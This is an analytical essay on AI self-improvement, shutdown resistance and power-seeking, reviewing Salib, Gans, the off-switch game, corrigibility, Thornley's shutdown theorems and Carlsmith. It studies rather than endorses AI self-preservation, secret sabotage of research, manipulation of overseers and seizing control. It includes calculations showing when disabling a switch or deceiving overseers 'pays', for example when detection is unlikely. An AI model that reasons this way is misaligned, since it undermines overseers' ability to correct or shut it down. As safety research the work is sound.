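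Salib thinks that even training the successor on the same function would fail to preserve the original machine's goals, because training may not make a system care about the function that scores it. The original might have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. Its successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would do better on the shared function, but by the original's standards it would be wasting metal. The original also couldn't copy its real goals into the successor, because they would be scattered over billions of parameters that it couldn't interpret.

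Some improvements carry less risk, such as running faster on better hardware without new training. Salib regards this as a limited kind of self-improvement, and points out that people would be more likely to notice it if it involved, for example, building a semiconductor factory. He also suspects that a large increase in speed could change a system's priorities, much as a human mind running at enormous speed would probably come to differ from the original person. This reply seems weak, because a system might get a long way with faster chips, better tools and more facts, and it could test each change before adopting the next. Salib's argument is more convincing for new rounds of training, because nobody can yet reliably predict what goals they will produce.

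In Salib's account, whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its present goals. A system that learns alignment first avoids the risk, and will improve itself as far as it can once it knows how. The result is the same if it learns to improve itself, then solves alignment, and only afterwards becomes able to recognise the risk. If it recognises the risk before it solves alignment, it pauses, though it may already have improved itself somewhat by then.

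Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. To improve itself deliberately, a system has to understand that a better version might act on different goals, and it has to be good at machine learning research. Improving itself safely is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than with the right ones. Most people can understand the danger in the *Terminator* films, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, if the systems can influence it. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, that would be good news, because people can already improve AI and so should be able to align it.

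Developments since 2024 fit Salib's order better than his pause. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, methods for aligning them remain imperfect, and progress has not levelled off. This is only weak evidence against his argument, because people still direct that research and the systems may not have the stable, long-term goals it assumes.

Even if each system preferred not to improve, competition might push them all to do so, as it seems to push AI companies. Salib thinks AI systems could cooperate better than people do. They might reveal their plans by showing each other their code, and a system facing an exact copy of itself could partly infer what the copy would do. There might also be very few systems to coordinate, or only one. He also suggests that they could stop people from building more capable models by corrupting research data, adding bugs,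 damaging hardware or producing false results that mislead researchers. They would have a motive that people lack, since developers tend to stop running obsolete models.

Salib presents secret sabotage of research as a way that AI systems might keep humanity from destroying itself. But the sabotage would also take one of the most important decisions about the future away from humans. A system's reluctance to improve itself could therefore give it a reason to resist human control.

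### Gans's model

Seven years before Salib, Gans reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. He starts from a "jungle economy", an economic model in which a stronger agent can take everything that a weaker one has. People's strength *s* runs from 0 to 1, and *f(s)* is the amount of resources held at each level. A paperclip AI begins with no strength and can buy a strength of *y* at a cost of *c(y)*. It chooses *y* to make this as large as possible:

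∫₀ʸ *f(s)* d*s* − *c(y)*

The integral adds up what the AI can take from everyone weaker than itself, and the second term subtracts what it used to become that strong. If every small increase in strength lets the AI take more than the increase uses up, the AI keeps getting stronger until it is stronger than everyone else and takes everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power efficiently it needs one that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would want power for its own sake. It would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches the specialist on. It does use research AIs, which cannot take its resources, and trades for whatever else it needs. Gans concludes that such an AI could not make people worse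 off.

The paperclip AI might try to build a specialist whose only goal was to gather resources and hand them over. Gans replies, in a version of the endless-rechecking argument, that the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power or that its maker would not need it again. Switching itself off would be irreversible, so it would keep accumulating power. His model thus depends on the same kind of maximiser as Bostrom's paperclip counter.

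Salib praises the model but calls two of its assumptions contestable: that AIs can improve only by building narrower specialists, and that they can't solve alignment. Gans also leaves open the large question of whether one integrated AI could learn new skills while staying committed to its original goal. If it could, it would need no specialist, and the model would again end with the AI taking everything.

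### When improvement is the end

In Salib's and Gans's arguments, machines refrain from improving themselves because improvement is only a means to their other goals. A paperclip maker, for example, ends up with fewer paperclips if it loses control of its improved successor. But a system whose final goal is to improve can't protect that goal by refusing to improve.

If the goal is unlimited capability and "self" covers a whole line of successors, the system has much less reason to fear that a successor's goals will differ from its own. A far more capable successor counts as a success even if it goes on to care about something else. Some caution still makes sense, because a successor that lost interest in improving might stop at ten times its maker's ability when a slower route would have led to a million times. The system might therefore spend longer choosing its next step, but it would still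 take one.

On the strict view of "self", Salib's argument applies to successors but not to upgrades. The system would avoid building a separate, more capable rival and would have reason to stop people from building one, but it would still seek better code and more hardware for itself.

Salib's argument applies almost unchanged to a system that wants to serve its user better or to become morally better. An assistant that becomes more capable but stops caring about the user has not become a better assistant. A system with either goal should be wary of any change that might damage its standards, and it could reasonably ask people to help check the results. This caution is therefore strongest when improvement serves some further purpose and weakest when the goal is unlimited capability, which is the most dangerous reading in the table.

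### Would it keep the goal?

Omohundro and Bostrom would expect a system that cares about long-run improvement to protect that goal from change. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose desires are randomly selected.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish instrumental rationality, or means-rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that because the convergence thesis is about means, it gives no grounds for calling an agent irrational merely for dropping an end.

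A critic on LessWrong illustrates Southan, Ward and Semler's argument with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is never instrumentally irrational. On the first day she has the goal and works on it. On the second day she does nothing about the wall, but painting it is no longer her goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to any end she has.

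One obvious objection, which the paper calls the delay objection, is that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she wants a blue wall at that moment and is choosing something that will prevent it. The paper answers that an agent normally must not deprive itself of the means it will need later, but that the goal itself is an exception, because someone who abandons a goal never fails to achieve a goal she still has. The critic responds that an agent is irrational when it fails to take a necessary means to its goal, not when it fails to achieve the goal, and that keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting the wall painted.

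For an expected-utility maximiser, the critic is right. A formula that another participant in the discussion proposed shows why. Let *u₀* be the agent's goal now, and *uₜ* the goal it will have at a later time *t*. The agent could score the future in either of two ways:

- by its present goal throughout, adding up *u₀(sₜ)* for the state of the world *sₜ* at each time
- by whatever goal it has at each time, adding up *uₜ(sₜ)*

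Marian presses the button if she scores the future by her present goal, because an unfinished wall gets a low score whatever she wants later. An agent that scores each moment by its goal at that moment would instead want to rewrite itself immediately so that its goals were very easy to achieve, much like a system that is allowed to choose its own measure of improvement.

Southan replied that the paper assumes neither method. His point was only that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, whether or not it satisfies anything. He accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he did not predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. He found it plausible that the systems people build will have preferences that protect themselves, but considered this a separate argument that relies on more assumptions about those systems.

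The dispute shows that whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it evaluates its future, not just on its having a goal. A standard maximiser evaluates the future by its present goal, so one that aims at unlimited capability has a reason to keep that aim, but other kinds of agent might abandon it.

MIRI doesn't expect the first systems able to rewrite themselves to have a single tidy goal to preserve. If Anyone Builds It describes a mess of odd drives that sometimes conflict, and an AI that settles those conflicts using other drives that are just as odd. It might remove something its developers wanted to keep. For instance, a system with something like human curiosity might decide that it would do better to replace it with a calculation of what each new piece of information is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that such reflection could undo in an afternoon any progress engineers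 had made towards humane goals. Their warning applies less to a system that already has a stable final goal, but it makes "improve yourself" a risky instruction for one that doesn't.

### People as partners

The forum post *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* considers a superhuman AI that values only learning and growing, which is nearly the same goal as self-improvement. It accepts that such a system would try to avoid shutdown and might see other agents as competitors. But it argues that the system would see people as partners, because they provide information, new ideas and feedback, maintain its electricity supply, and make the electronic components it runs on. The post concludes that the system would want people to survive and do well, as a means to its own growth.

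Readers of the post replied that this usefulness could be temporary. Once robots could do the repairs and the system could learn from other AI minds, people would have less to offer, but they would still be a threat if left free. One reader suggested that a system seeking as much information as possible might learn what it could from contented humans while it gained power, then put people in awful but novel situations to learn more.

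The post compares the partnership to farming, in which humans breed and feed the animals they eat. A reader pointed out that farms kill male chicks at birth because they can't lay eggs, and breed turkeys so heavy that they can't stand. An AI that needed people only for maintenance could similarly breed them to be good with their hands and bad at thinking critically.

The partnership argument gives an AI a fairly good reason not to kill people early on, while it depends on them, but it gives us much less reason to expect people to stay in charge. Even in the post's optimistic story, the AI protects humanity from nuclear weapons and dangerous virus research by whatever means work, including deception, coercion and sabotage, and people may not understand why it has restricted what they can do.

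## Shutdown and correction as obstacles

A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has no wish to live. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a line from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot only has to compare what happens if it keeps running with what happens if it doesn't, and recognize that it can fetch the coffee only in the first case.

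This reasoning applies to goals that take time and need the agent itself. Clark points out that an agent could sometimes hand the job to someone else, or start a process that finishes without it, in which case shutdown wouldn't set back its goal. A system whose goal is unlimited capability for the program now running can't do either, because a capable successor wouldn't count and the job never ends. Premise 3 is sound for that system, but much weaker for one that only has to pass a test next week. Cuts to a system's computing budget are a smaller obstacle of the same kind, since they slow the job down without ending it.

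Premise 4 is that people can interfere, and for now they can. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that we might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". People can also change a system's goal while leaving it running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) argues that an ordinary maximiser has reason to resist this too, even if it fully understands that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

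### What the switch is worth

Suppose finishing a job is worth 100 to a system, failing to finish is worth nothing, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch the system off first. Leaving the switch alone then has an expected value of 90. If trying to disable the switch carries a 5% chance of failing and leaving the job unfinished, disabling it is worth 95, and a system that maximises expected value will do so. If that chance is 20%, disabling the switch is worth only 80, so the system will leave it alone even though it still has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

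The value of the job affects this choice only if the attempt to disable the switch also uses a fixed amount of resources, such as time or computing power. Otherwise, whether the job is worth 100 or a million, the system would disable the switch only when the attempt was less likely to fail than people were to switch it off. With a 5% chance of ruin, disabling the switch raises the system's chance of finishing by five percentage points, so it is worth using resources valued at up to 5 for a job worth 100, and up to 50,000 for a job worth a million.

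People have some control over how likely a system is to be shut down and how likely an attempt to resist is to fail. A hidden second switch makes an attempt more likely to fail, though a superintelligence would presumably be good at finding it. If people have a record of switching systems off only for good reasons, a well-behaved system is less likely to be shut down and so has less to gain from resisting.

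The calculation also assumes that the system cares only about finishing the job. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many final goals, and that what helps one goal may not help the goals as a whole. If the system in the example also cared about respecting people's wishes, and defying them counted as a loss of 10, then disabling the switch would be worth 85 even at the lower risk, so the system would leave the switch alone. Thorstad is right that the general argument needs assumptions about which goals a system has and how heavily it weights them. But the description of a system whose only goal is unlimited capability already includes those assumptions.

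### The Veto Variable

Clark's *The Veto Variable* generalizes the point about shutdown to human override. If *v* is the probability that people will intervene and *L* is the loss the system expects when they do, then their power to intervene gives the system an expected loss of *v* × *L*. In the example above, that is 0.1 × 100, or the 10-point difference between 100 and 90. This expected loss arises for almost any goal that takes time.

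Clark adds the condition that the agent must hold its goal as "settled", meaning that it sees no corrective value in human intervention. Being certain about its goal isn't enough, because it might still expect people to catch its mistakes, and self-improvement offers plenty of chances to make them. If a system has a 20% chance of ruining itself with a faulty upgrade, its overseers would catch half of those faults, and there is a separate 10% chance that they switch it off needlessly, then its chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, if it leaves them in charge, and 80% if it gets rid of them. Disabling the switch would then slightly reduce its chance of finishing, even if the attempt carried no risk.

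If the goal is settled, people's power to intervene is a pure cost, but it doesn't follow that the system will act against them. Clark grants that knowing the direction of the incentive without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". He compares each possible response with simply putting up with the veto, using this formula for the net gain:

*R* = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance that the response works, Δ is how much of the loss it recovers, and *c* is what the system gives up to make the attempt. The last term covers the chance *p* that the attempt provokes an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened. That intervention would cause a loss of *d′*, compared with the loss *d* that the system already expected.

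Suppose the system in the coffee-sized example above, with *d* = 10, considers a campaign to talk its overseers out of ever using the switch. The campaign uses up 1 point and has an even chance of recovering 8 of the 10 points. If there is a 10% chance that the overseers find out and shut the system down, at a loss of 90, the net gain is 4 − 1 − 9 = −6, and the system does better to comply. If the chance of detection is 1%, the net gain is 4 − 1 − 0.9 = 2.1, and the campaign is worthwhile. The two cases differ only in the system's skill at avoiding detection.

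The formula also applies to the argument that an AI would want people as partners. Removing humanity would save the system 10 points, but it would also lose the electricity, chips and repairs that people supply. If those are worth 30 points, the system would end up 20 points worse off even if it were certain to succeed. But this does little to protect the few people who control the switch, since a system could lock them out and keep the rest of the economy running.

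Clark also argues that even a goal of promoting human welfare wouldn't make a system respect the veto. Such a system can't gain by wiping people out, but it might gain by manipulating its overseers. If it adds up the welfare of eight billion people, and manipulation harms only the 100 overseers, the harm falls on one person in 80 million. Clark allows two main exceptions. A system might treat people's autonomy as a rule it must never break, or it might count loss of control over their government as a harm to everyone who is governed. In either case, manipulation would no longer count as a negligible harm just because there are few overseers. A system told to become morally better would therefore need quite a specific idea of morality before people could rely on it to respect the veto.

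### When it pays to ask

An agent that is unsure about its goal can have a positive reason to keep its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a simple game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or state its plan and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

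Suppose that developers tell a system to improve itself, and it finds an upgrade that would make it much faster but less careful. It thinks there is a 60% chance that they had speed in mind, in which case the upgrade is worth +60 to them. There is a 40% chance that they wanted reliability, in which case it is worth −80. The system's three options have these expected values:

- installing the upgrade at once: 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 80 = 4
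- switching itself off: 0
- asking first: 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0 = 36

Asking is so valuable because an informed developer allows the upgrade when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the system keeps all of the possible gain and avoids the loss. Disabling the switch would lose this advantage, so a rational system of this kind protects its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

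The result depends on the system treating the human's decision as evidence about the upgrade. If lightning had a 10% chance of knocking the system out while it waited, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and installing the upgrade at once would be better. A system that treats shutdown by its developers as the same kind of random hazard has no reason to wait for their decision.

Whether the system should ask also depends on how often the developers are wrong. If they make the wrong decision with probability *e*, asking is worth 36 − 68*e*, which is better than acting alone as long as they are wrong less than about 47% of the time. The margin is this wide only because the system is so unsure of what the developers want. If it were 99% confident that they wanted speed, acting at once would be worth 58.6, and it would ask only if they made mistakes less than about 1.3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell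 and colleagues find a similar pattern in a model where people are more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence that was confident about what we wanted might likewise consider all of us too error-prone to be given an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But designers can't simply make a system as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot with too much uncertainty defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this inefficiency grows more steeply when the robot has more actions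 to choose from, and a superintelligence would have an enormous number.

The system's uncertainty may also disappear as it learns, which is harmless if it learns what people really want but dangerous if it becomes confident in a wrong answer. Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection in 2015. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction, expecting to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist any attempt to stop it drugging them, because none of its uncertainty was about whether drugging people was a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, consult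 them, and then decide what to do. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be sure that deferring would teach it our actual preferences.

The biggest assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. If a system told to "improve yourself" aims to improve in the sense its developers meant, it may be unsure what that is. The developers know something it needs to know, so the game applies. But the system might instead aim to become more capable by a measure of its own. It may then be unsure which upgrade will work best, but the developers' preferences are irrelevant to that question. It might still consult them for their engineering knowledge, at least until its own surpassed theirs.

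### Making a maximiser indifferent

Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could remove the incentive to resist correction or shutdown. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least reports them), and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself and builds new systems. They then studied a small part of the problem, a maximiser with a shutdown button.

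The obvious method is to give the agent its normal goal until someone presses the shutdown button, and the goal of shutting down after that. But it is hard to choose how much shutting down should be worth to the agent. If normal work is worth 100 and shutting down is worth 50, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 150, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something frightening. Only a value of 100 avoids both problems, and the value of normal work keeps changing. If it rose to 120, an agent that had been indifferent would start guarding the button.

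Utility indifference, a technique Stuart Armstrong developed, solves this part by adding a correction that keeps the two payoffs equal whatever happens. Soares and colleagues prove that the resulting agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up anything to make a press more or less likely. The agent still maximises expected utility, so doing that doesn't by itself force an agent to resist shutdown, and whether it resists depends on what its utility function rewards.

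But before anyone presses the button, the agent also behaves as though nobody ever will. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a device that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The device doesn't change the odds, but the agent would now expect 10, because it considers only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin has landed heads. In a more serious case, an agent might arrange to do something destructive after any bad news, so that people would shut it down.

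The other fault matters more for a system told to improve itself. An indifferent agent won't give up anything, however small, to make sure that the systems it builds also obey the shutdown button. If it is writing software for heavy machinery and can save a second by leaving out the shutdown code, it will leave the code out. A self-improving system keeps writing new versions of itself, so it could lose its shutdown button this way without trying to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable and this one harder, and they concluded that the shutdown problem was still far from solved.

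### Having no preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of the difficulty in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem is that an agent whose preferences meet some fairly mild conditions will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

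Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will nearly always prefer either to keep running or to be shut down. Suppose an agent discovers facts for us, and can discover from zero to five of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it has to prefer more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways of pairing a short life with a long one. Thornley shows that if the agent always either prefers one option to another or regards them as exactly equal, it can lack a preference in at most six of these pairs. In at least 30, it would rather live longer or stop sooner, so it has a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

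Thornley's third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for a larger gain later. An agent with no patience would not be very useful, but Thornley shows that an agent with even a little will in some cases accept a worse result now to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. A system set on long-run self-improvement would be very patient.

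Thorstad thinks the first theorem ignores how an agent might respond to being asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once people have asked it to, because the request is evidence that carrying on could turn out very badly. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike defying them, which would break one of Thornley's conditions, that the agent doesn't mind in itself whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thornley considers training agents to dislike tampering, but doubts that anyone could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. Thorstad answers that we would need this training only if the agent was otherwise ready to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, and nobody has shown that agents will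 be like that.

This is a good reply for systems that have picked up some concern for people, as the dog has, but it doesn't help with a system whose only aim is to become more capable. That system would learn from a shutdown request mainly that someone was about to shut it down.

Thornley's own solution drops a different condition, the requirement that the agent can rank every pair of options or count them as equal. People often can't do this. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes someone with no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, who nevertheless prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If this person counted pistachio and mint as exactly equal, they would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. They don't, so their preferences have a gap, meaning that they neither rank pistachio and mint nor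 count them as equal.

Thornley proposes to train agents with a gap of this kind between lives of different lengths. The agent would have preferences between two lives only if they lasted equally long, and would otherwise choose at random. With some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. It works out how best to use an hour if it has an hour, and a year if it has a year. Disabling the switch makes a long life more likely, but the effort makes both the hour and the year go slightly worse. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone, even if its only goal is to make paperclips. If its goal were greater capability instead, it would improve itself as much as it could in whatever time people gave it.

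Thornley argues that clever trading partners couldn't exploit these gaps if the agent made plans and kept to them. He also reports that he and his co-authors trained simple agents in this way with good results. Clark accepts that the argument of *The Veto Variable* doesn't cover an agent with incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects this approach with the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown problem as a special case of games in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it has to learn.

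Thorstad objects that this kind of safety sacrifices too much performance. He describes tests by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button to make the game longer. In one grid, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it whenever the extra steps bring in more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, however many coins it would miss by stopping early. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit. But the loss arises when the agent has to decide for itself whether to go on. Developers who want a longer run can often leave the machine on, so in practice the loss may be smaller than in the grid.

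### Wanting to stop

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and suggest building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get work out of such a system, its developers would make shutdown hard to reach. They might keep the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open the safe once the system has finished its tasks. If the system learned to hack, it would break into the safe and switch itself off, which would alert the developers to a dangerous ability. Developers could also get the system to improve itself by promising to open the safe when it reaches a certain standard.

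Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down largely avoids the endless rechecking that makes even limited goals risky, because a system can't do anything after it shuts down. It also can't wrongly believe that it has succeeded, because a system that still has beliefs knows that it is still running.

Soares and colleagues had warned that a system that wants to be shut down would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could make bad behaviour a poor route to shutdown, for example by cutting the system's computing power until it was nearly off but could do nothing more to hasten its shutdown. If developers got this wrong, the system would switch itself off and they could try again. This is reassuring if the system can switch itself off, but less so if it needs people's help, since frightening them might be the quickest way to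 get it. Goldstein and Robinson are more cautious about superintelligent systems.

A shutdown-seeking system that regarded all its copies as itself might also try to destroy the world to make sure that none of them survived. Conitzer (2026) shares this worry in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, noting that we don't want an AI "to shut itself down by blowing up the world". Whether or not the proposal is good engineering, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that any rational agent must try to survive. A system that aims to be switched off can be as intelligent and consistent as a paperclip maximiser.

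Goldstein and Robinson accept that a system whose goal is to be shut down might still resist attempts to remove that goal, because without it the system would be less likely to shut down. Its developers could switch it off whenever they liked, but they might have trouble giving it a different goal.

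## From useful power to human disempowerment

A system that people can switch off may have a reason to weaken their control, but this leads to human disempowerment only if two more premises hold. Removing that obstacle must be worth the effort and risk to the system (premise 5), and the system must go so far that people permanently lose control of their future (premise 6).

Bostrom's definition of convergent instrumental values takes the first of these steps within a single sentence. It begins with things that would help agents achieve their goals, and ends with things that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue. Thorstad separates these claims and adds a stronger one, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

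- **Goal Realization:** several things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

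When applied to people and money, the two weaker claims are true and the strongest is false. Nearly everyone has a use for more money, and most people work for a wage, but hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because the odds are poor, but also because most people find world domination rather unappealing.

Human restraint is an imperfect guide to how machines would behave, because few people ever get a real chance at absolute power, and some who did took it. But Thorstad is right that the argument has to show that an AI system would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity to get it. A system that wanted more power only as much as most people do might ask for no more than a larger computing budget.

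### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail.

Pursuing power can even defeat a goal. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to improve its own mind or develop advanced technology would delay the milk. Similarly, a system told to improve itself before a test next week could gain computing power by seizing a thousand data centres, but that might take longer than a week.

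Writers on AI often say that a system "will be incentivised" to gain power. Gallow points out that this could mean that power would be useful to the system or that the system would be rational to seek it. He complains that people argue for the first claim and then draw conclusions that depend on the second.

### When seizing control pays

An expected-utility maximiser would decide whether to seize control by comparing the attempt with its best alternative. Suppose full control of the world's resources is worth *C* to the system, a failed attempt is worth *F*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The system could instead take a permitted route, improving itself with whatever people allow it to use. That route yields *L* and works with probability *r*. Seizing control pays only if

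*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *r* × *L*

If control is worth 100, failure is worth 0, and the permitted route has a 95% chance of yielding 80, the permitted route's expected value is 76. The system should try to seize control only if the attempt has more than a 76% chance of success.

If people allow the system so few resources that the permitted route yields only 10, the threshold falls to 9.5%, and trying to take control can be worthwhile even when it will probably fail. If instead the system's goal is fully met at 80, control is worth no more to it than success by the permitted route, and the threshold rises to 95%. With a 50% chance of taking control, only the system with few resources would try.

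How people treat AI systems could therefore affect how dangerous those systems are. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that power-seeking is more likely to end in catastrophe under hostile conditions, where people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take their labour, and routinely frustrate their goals.

The calculation can also include what the system would have to do to gain power. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present job, how much she wants the money, how likely she is to succeed, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. The money is also worth less to her because she would have to spend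 it while on the run.

The system needs a higher chance of success if it dislikes the means or fears failure. If the system in the first example counted deceiving people as a loss of 10, whether or not the attempt worked, it would need an 86% chance of success instead of 76%. If it didn't mind deceiving them but valued failure at −100, because people would then dismantle it, it would need an 88% chance.

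Developers can try to influence both a system's goals and what it is able to do. Carlsmith compares this to preventing crime, which societies do partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. Neither approach has to work perfectly if together they make the permitted option the better choice.

A small chance of failure can matter a great deal when a system has little left to gain. Bostrom described a system that takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith replies that a takeover looks much less attractive if the attempt has even a 1% chance of getting the system shut down and its paperclip destroyed. If the system is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, checking can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so the risk is about ten times the possible benefit. Carlsmith thinks a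 similar objection applies to the slogan "can't fetch the coffee if you're not god emperor".

### If taking over is easy

The best defence of premise 5 is that a superintelligence would hardly ever fail. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument implicitly depends on this, since it concerns a system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system needn't worry about failure, and if it dislikes one method, it can usually find another. For example, a system with a rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as a lie. Even a slight preference for being in control would then be enough reason for it to take over.

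If the chance of success in the earlier example is 99.9%, seizing control is worth 99.9, well above the 76 from the permitted route. Even the system whose goal is fully met at 80 would now try to seize control, because 0.999 × 80 is about 79.9, which is still more than 76. A limited goal makes a takeover less attractive, but it doesn't rule one out if a takeover is more reliable than depending on people's permission.

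Even an easy takeover might not be worth it to a system that also cares about other things. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a paperclip and also to spend the coming week with their family. If taking over the world means leaving home for a month of hacking and building infrastructure, they may accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. Power may also be worth less once the system considers what it would have to do to get it. A person might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no interest in one they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

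Gallow has a more general answer to the claim that a superintelligence could gain power at little cost: "A cost is something you don't want." Anyone who says the costs would be low is therefore assuming something about what the system wants. If the orthogonality thesis is right, that assumption needs further evidence.

This answer seems only partly right. A more capable system can do the same job with less time and fewer machines, so some drawbacks of acting do shrink as ability grows, for almost any goal. But if a system's goals count against deceiving or hurting people, greater ability doesn't make them count against it any less. Gallow's answer works well when nobody knows the system's goals. It is much weaker for a system whose only goal is unlimited capability, because that goal gives the system a reason to avoid harming people only if harming them would slow its improvement.

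For such a system, the danger that people will build a rival also adds up over time. Suppose the 5% chance that the permitted route fails applies to each decade. Over a century, the route's reliability falls to about 60%, and the threshold for seizing control falls from 76% to about 48%. A patient system could still have good reason to wait if its chances of success were improving.

The first superintelligence might not be able to take over so easily. Carlsmith finds such a takeover disturbingly plausible if AI abilities increase extremely fast. But he expects many slightly weaker AI systems to exist by then, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the most capable one. People could still lose control if the weaker systems joined the stronger one or each pursued its own aims.

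### Where this falls in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's six-step argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to show how the usefulness of power could lead to catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over humans. Each step assumes that the earlier ones are true. The fourth step requires power-seeking that causes roughly $1 trillion of damage, and the fifth requires the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps would prove true by 2070 at about 5% when he published the report in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

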